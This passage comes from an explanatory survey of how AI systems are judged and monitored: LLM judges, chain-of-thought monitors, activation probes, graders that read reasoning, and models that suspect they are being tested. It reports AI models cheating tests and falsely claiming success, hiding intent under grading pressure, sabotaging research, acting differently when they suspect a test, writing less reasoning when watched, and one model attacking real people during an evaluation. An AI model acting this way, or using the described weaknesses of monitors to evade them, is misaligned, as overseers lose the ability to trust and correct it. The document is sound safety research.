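Self-preference also undermines calibration. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, and one of them also acts as the judge. An operator calibrates the judge's scores on the other model's answers, so the estimate for that model is right. But the judge scores its own answers more generously, so the same calibration puts its accuracy at 90%, a false ten-point lead. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* finds that even moderate differences in how a judge treats models can distort such estimates, and that comparisons between models are distorted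 most.

Calibrating a judge's scores on one model's answers may not make them accurate for another model's. A test that looks for changes in the questions would miss this, because both models can answer identical questions. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) recommends checking each new model separately by comparing people's ratings of some of its answers with the judge's calibrated scores. If the average difference isn't close to zero, the operator should recalibrate or stop reporting absolute scores for that model.

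Escalation doesn't help with mistakes that both judges make. JEV reported 100% confidence on 2,332 of the cases that Li and colleagues tested, and according to the benchmarks' labels it was wrong on about 50 of them. GPT-6 was right on at most two of those 50. Some of this overlap comes from correlated errors, and some comes from mistakes in the labels.

### When people disagree about the answer

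One member of Li's team rechecked disputed labels without seeing the originals or the judges' verdicts. The corrections reduced GPT-6's apparent mistakes in judging 240 answers to factual questions from 32 to four. An operator who trusted the original labels would have thought GPT-6 far too confident.

Those labels were wrong, but other questions may have no right label. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. A judge that chooses A with 60% confidence is well calibrated if the label comes from one randomly chosen person. If the label is the majority's choice, A is always correct and the judge should have reported nearly 100% confidence. So the same judge can be well calibrated or badly underconfident, depending on how the researchers collected their labels.

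Jung and colleagues checked whether their cascade abstained on questions that divide people. They collected three to five human opinions on each pair of chatbot answers and measured the share held by the majority. This share averaged 90% on pairs the cascade judged and 82% on pairs it declined. The cascade therefore tended to decline pairs on which people disagreed more, and neither answer length nor shared wording explained the difference. But 82% is fairly weak agreement, since three people answering at random would average 75%. The cascade also judged some pairs on which people disagreed, and its measured agreement with humans on those pairs depends partly on which people the researchers asked.

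Disagreement over labels can break a guarantee even when the cases haven't changed. Zhang describes work by Liu, Qiao and colleagues on models that turn questions into database queries and abstain when unsure. The team set the threshold for abstaining to keep errors at 10%, using automatic labels based on what the queries returned. When experts judged the accepted queries without seeing those labels, the error rate was between 17% and 20%. The guarantee applied to errors as measured by the automatic labels, and some queries labeled correct were wrong in the experts' judgment.

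### Safety research that is hard to check

Disputed labels become much more serious when the question is whether an AI system is safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute make this argument about a popular plan for aligning very capable AI. Under the plan, AI agents would do more and more of the alignment research, and each generation would help to establish that the next one is safe. They argue that this could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

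One argument starts from tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. An example is deciding what an honesty test on today's model implies about a stronger model in a situation nobody can safely test. Agents trained on human approval learn to produce work that people approve of. This training removes many of the mistakes that reviewers can see, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones they don't notice, even if no agent intends this.

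Combining the results is a second problem. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on a theory of how models behave that has a 5% chance of being false, they could all be wrong at least one time in 20. The uncertainty stated in each paper could be accurate, and the overall assessment would still be far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to share more assumptions than human research does, since the AI agents writing it may have the same weights and training data.

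Human science has these problems too, but later experiments usually expose the mistakes. In alignment, the experiment that exposes a mistake might be the release of a dangerous model. Charlie Griffin calls such tasks "unsafe to verify" in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the institute.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Bowkis and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures show that models can present failure as success. But people could measure these rates because they already knew the tasks were impossible, so the rates don't show how often similar mistakes get past reviewers in real research.

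Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) had already offered what is probably the best reply, that much alignment research is empirical and resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Agents could do this part first, and the results could then help people evaluate the more conceptual work. Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* makes the related argument that people don't need to solve the whole problem themselves, but only to build a "minimal viable product", an automated researcher good enough to help with the rest.

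This reply works well for the early stages, when people still choose the questions and interpret the results, but it is weaker for the final assessment. Bowkis and colleagues note that even routine-looking experiments involve judgement calls, such as which bad behaviours to look for, and somebody still has to decide what the experiments imply about a more capable model. Carlsmith also concedes that some alignment research might be especially hard to evaluate. Another objection, from a commenter on the LessWrong version of the paper, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, is that its model of research leaves out how scientific communities often reinterpret puzzling results by bringing in outside perspectives. Outsiders who reject a shared assumption could catch the ten-paper mistake if they have time to read the papers before the model's release.

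Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that could settle parts of the dispute. Researchers could give agents finished research projects whose results appeared after their training data ended, and see whether the agents reach the right conclusions. They could also ask agents to predict sets of related events, to test whether the agents' confidence accounts for pieces of evidence that are likely to be wrong together.

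## Monitors that read an AI system's reasoning or internal activations

Judges grade what a system produces. Two other kinds of monitor use evidence of how the system produced it.

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A reasoning monitor is a second model that reads the chain of thought for signs of trouble. OpenAI found in 2025 that its models often stated their intentions plainly in it, even writing "Let's hack" before cheating on a task.

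A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's activations, so it doesn't need the text. Activations are the long list of numbers that each layer of the model produces as it processes each token. Most probes multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and convert the total into a score between 0 and 1. This takes little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway.

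Developers who monitor a model's reasoning assume that the written reasoning reflects what drives the model's behaviour, and that training has not rewarded the model for reasoning that merely looks good. Developers who use a probe to read the model's activations assume that the activations still mean what they meant when researchers trained the probe, even after the model is retrained. Developers measure the accuracy of both kinds of monitor in tests, so they also assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

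The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can work out from the available evidence what an AI system is doing and whether it matches what they wanted. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report on the institute's tests of new models, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

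### Influences missing from the reasoning

One way to check whether a model's reasoning reflects what drives its answer is to add something to the prompt that changes the answer, then see whether the reasoning mentions it. Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, did this with seven models and four kinds of task: making everyday choices, such as which airline to fly with; rating work, such as essays and job applications; answering hard multiple-choice questions; and writing code using a library of the model's choice. The added details, such as a user's remark that one airline had faced criticism over its labour practices, were irrelevant to the task but still shifted the answers.

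Each detail came in two versions. In the implicit version, it was part of the context, like the remark about the airline. In the explicit version, the prompt told the model to act on the detail and hide that it had done so. A monitor built on GPT-5 then read the reasoning and judged whether the detail had influenced the model. Being told which detail to look for made the monitor's task easier.

In the explicit version, the monitor detected 60% to 94% of the changed answers, because the models tended to mention the instruction in their reasoning. In the implicit version, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower on two of the four tasks, 11 points lower on a third and about the same on the fourth. On the everyday choices, the monitor detected only 16% of the changes. Detection fell to 5% when the researchers added an instruction like one a developer might use to reduce bias, although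 the details still changed the models' answers. A developer who saw fewer alarms after adding such an instruction might conclude that it had worked.

Most earlier tests of reasoning monitors used prompts that told the model to hide something or gave it a reason to, so their results may be too optimistic. *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI's broad set of tests, included both kinds of prompt and found most models "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable".

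A model may be able to act on a small bias without reasoning in writing, but a complicated plan might force it to write its reasoning out. To test this, Duzan and Cooper Stickland replaced the remark about the airline with a chain of facts scattered through the prompt. The airline operated under another company's licence, that company hired a contractor, and the contractor had withheld overtime pay. The models could connect these facts reliably only by reasoning in writing. Detection rose from 12% to 51%, so the monitor still missed about half of the changed answers. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) also reports similar failures in four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families.

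Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, which AISI measures by having them answer maths questions with no written steps. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. This means that a more complicated plan could leave no written trace, though it doesn't show that GPT-6 hides its reasoning.

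Developers may be able to reverse some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models to write more informative reasoning made them easier to monitor in a range of settings. It is not yet clear how well the improvement survives further training.

### Reasoning that doesn't match the answer

Adding a detail to the prompt means running the model again, so it can't check transcripts that already exist. Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, offers a weaker check that can. A language model reads each transcript and asks whether the answer follows from the reasoning. It looks for six kinds of mismatch:

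- The reasoning doesn't engage with the question.
- It argues for incompatible conclusions.
- It is too confused to reach any conclusion.
- It reaches one conclusion and the answer gives another.
- It raises considerations that the answer ignores.
- It is too thin to have produced the answer.

Santano tested the scanner on 60 labelled transcripts, more than half of them edited by hand to introduce a mismatch. Overall, 96% of the scanner's findings were right (its precision), and its hit rate was 71%. It did not correctly classify any of the five transcripts whose reasoning contradicted itself. These figures may slightly overstate the scanner's performance, because Santano chose its model, Claude Opus 4.6, partly for its results on the same transcripts.

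On transcripts from real safety evaluations, the scanner found mismatches in 0% to 26% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The highest rate was for Gemini 3.1 Pro on multiple-choice questions about the stages of a model's training. But Google provides only a summary of that model's reasoning, and the summary may have left out the step that led to the answer. Anyone who monitors summaries also assumes they are accurate.

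A mismatch is a reason to distrust a transcript, but finding none doesn't establish that the reasoning is honest. If a remark about labour practices sways a model's choice, and the model then justifies that choice with a tidy argument about ticket prices, the scanner won't flag the transcript.

AISI made a similar comparison to look for research sabotage. It gave models a work history that already included reasoning about sabotage, then examined the cases where the model continued the sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning didn't match how it presented its work in 65% of these cases, compared with 5% to 8% for two earlier Claude models. AISI doesn't know why. The reasoning in these cases still contained evidence of the sabotage, which a monitor that read only the model's reports to users would have missed.

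### Good reasoning and bad monitors

Even reasoning that accurately reflects a model's computation is useful only if the monitor can evaluate it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that researchers often treat faithfulness and monitorability as the same thing. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produces the answer. A behaviour is monitorable if a monitor detects it more accurately than a simple baseline on new cases. In one case study, the monitor failed despite some evidence that the reasoning was faithful. In another, the monitor succeeded, but faithfulness remained unproven.

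In the first, the model DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in code. The researchers trained a probe to detect whether the model's reasoning identified a flaw, then removed the pattern of activations that the probe relied on. Removing this pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. The researchers count this as evidence that the pattern influences the verdict, but the evidence is fairly weak because removing one of the random patterns had nearly as large an effect.

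A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the reference answer. It agreed with the human grade 42% of the time, while marking every analysis correct would have agreed 53% of the time. Across DeepSeek-14B and two other models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

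In one of these cases, DeepSeek claimed that special characters inside text would make a program reserve too little memory for it. The claim is wrong because the functions that measure and copy the text both stop at the same character. The jury unanimously accepted the claim, while a second human expert with the same information rejected it. Overall, this expert agreed with the original human grades far more often than the jury did.

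In the second case study, models answered factual questions with and without a hint that appealed to an authority. The monitor correctly identified which answers had changed, but so did a rule that looked only at the final answer. Seven attempts to find a compact mechanism for the behaviour inside the model failed, though one may still exist.

The simple rule in the second study is a useful check for any reasoning monitor. If a version of the monitor that never receives the reasoning does just as well, there is no evidence that the reasoning helps. The monitor's test results could then stay the same even if the reasoning became uninformative. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers list each link between a model's computation and the monitor's verdict, and state whether they have tested or assumed it.

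### What a probe's score means

Probes need a similar comparison, with classifiers that read only the text. Li and colleagues' probes detected whether DeepSeek's reasoning contained particular steps with AUCs between 0.84 and 0.98, but text-only classifiers did about as well. The probes may therefore have detected what the model had written rather than anything about how it reached its answer.

A probe can also detect failures accurately but too late to prevent them. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied responses in which a model starts repeating itself and continues until it reaches a 4,096-token limit. Suppose the repetition begins at token 2,000, and three probes raise their first alarms at tokens 1,800, 2,100 and 4,096. All three correctly identify the response as a failure, so the usual measures rate them equally. Only the first gives anyone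 time to intervene before the repetition starts.

De Negri and colleagues' method requires someone to mark where each failure begins. It sets each probe's threshold so that the probe flags at most a chosen share of healthy responses, 5% in the main tests, and then measures when the probe raises alarms. In the model Apertus, probes at every layer separated failed from healthy responses with an AUC above 0.96. But in the 256 tokens just before the repetition began, the probe at the best layer flagged seven times as many tokens as the probe at the worst layer. A rule that raised an alarm only at the token limit also had a nearly perfect AUC, although it could never give a warning.

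Probes trained for early warning worked on two of the three models, Apertus and Llama, where the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the repetition. On Mistral, the median first alarm came after the repetition had begun. These are small models, and the failure is easy to see. With deception, it would be harder to tell whether an alarm came in time, because the first deceptive token would be harder to identify.

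The difference between the models is also a reason to be cautious about retraining. A probe's weights are fixed, but retraining can change how a model represents information. Suppose a probe relies on one activation that averages 3 when the model is lying and 0 when it is honest. If retraining moves this signal to a different activation, the probe will receive values near 0 whether or not the model is lying, and it will give every response a low score, just as it would if the model had become honest.

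A developer can check for this by keeping a set of texts with known labels and running them through the model after each round of retraining. If the probe no longer separates honest texts from dishonest ones, it needs retraining too. The developer can reuse the labels, so the check takes little work, but it covers only the kinds of dishonesty in the stored texts. The retrained model might represent a new kind differently.

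### When training grades the reasoning

Developers train reasoning models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader can read the reasoning, an admission of cheating may lower the score. Training then discourages the admission but not necessarily the cheating. OpenAI warned in 2025 that models under strong pressure of this kind can learn to hide their intent while continuing to misbehave. A monitor that reads the reasoning would then raise fewer alarms, and the model would appear to have improved.

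Anthropic and OpenAI have both exposed models' reasoning to graders by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes Anthropic's cases. One technical error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error exposed less than 0.01% of samples in Opus 4.6's training, mostly near the end. Anthropic also exposed Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because it had not clearly decided whether to avoid doing so. A section heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, refers to exposing reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

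Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, suggests two checks. The first is to read 100 random samples of exactly what the graders receive. If 8% of all the graders' inputs contain reasoning that should not be there, the chance of missing it is about 1 in 4,000. But if only 0.01% do, the same audit has about a 1% chance of finding any. The second check is to change only the reasoning in a transcript and grade it again. If the score changes by more than the grader's usual random variation, the reasoning is affecting it. A program can run this check on many transcripts.

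OpenAI found its mistake by running an automated system, built to detect graded reasoning, on past training runs. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. When OpenAI checked for damage, it found that giving graders access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the scores they gave, and that the model's monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training.

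The Redwood reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI, saying that this evidence removed about 80% of the added concern about deploying the models. But the reviewer described a failure that the evidence would not rule out. Suppose the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, or about 15 in every million attempts overall, and received a lower training score each time. It could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. The monitorability score would not change, and the developer would lose the only written evidence of the goal. The reviewer put the probability that training had suppressed concerning statements of this kind at perhaps 3%.

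Preventing these mistakes would not guarantee honest reasoning. The reviewer points out that rewarding polished answers can also change how a model reasons, and that new models can inherit habits from older models whose outputs they learn from. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) therefore proposes that developers regularly publish a small set of indicators so that independent evaluators can track whether reasoning is becoming less informative.

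### When a model suspects a test

A monitor's test results apply to real use only if the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use. This assumption fails when the model changes its behaviour because it identifies a prompt as a likely test. Comparing test inputs with real ones, as in the shift tests described earlier, might not reveal the problem, because the model can identify a prompt as a likely test even when it looks realistic to people.

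AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The test therefore provides very little evidence about how the model behaves when it doesn't consider this possibility.

Suppose the model behaved well in all 1,000 cases, and in 960 of them it wrote that it might be in a test. For those 960, the evaluators could be 95% confident that the rate of misbehaviour was below about 0.3%. For the other 40, they could only be 95% confident that it was below about 7%. If the model seldom thinks about tests in real use, the 7% limit is the relevant one. Even that limit assumes that the 40 cases are typical and that the model had no suspicions it didn't write down.

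The 96% measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test. The model did not necessarily conclude each time that it was in one, or behave differently as a result. The figure also doesn't measure how often the model considers this possibility in real use. If it does so just as often when working for customers, the test may represent deployment better than the figure suggests. Counting such remarks in real transcripts would help settle this.

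*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25* summarises an experiment on whether suspicion of being tested changes behaviour in OpenAI models trained against covert rule-breaking. The researchers edited the models' reasoning to remove or add awareness of being tested. Removing it raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while adding it lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary test would therefore have underestimated how often these models misbehave when they don't suspect they are being tested.

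Developers don't always report how awareness of a test affects a model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator used tools that read the model's internal states and a judge scored each transcript. The judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

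Models can also become more aware of oversight without anyone intending it. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models increasingly reasoned about grading and oversight during some training that aimed only to make them more capable. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI also found that AI agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. A monitor may therefore have less reasoning to read when tested on agents that know about it than when used on agents that don't.

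A model that suspects a test may also behave worse. During a security evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that nothing is real.

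The intrusions by Anthropic's models, mentioned earlier, happened in evaluations built by an outside partner. Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such cases.

The company wrongly assumed that its first search for such cases covered all the relevant transcripts. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. But the process of collecting those transcripts, which an AI agent had helped with, had missed a set. Staff noticed this in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January.

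Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding the known incidents is some evidence that the new search worked, much like a test with planted cases, but it is weaker evidence that the search would find incidents that look different from those four.
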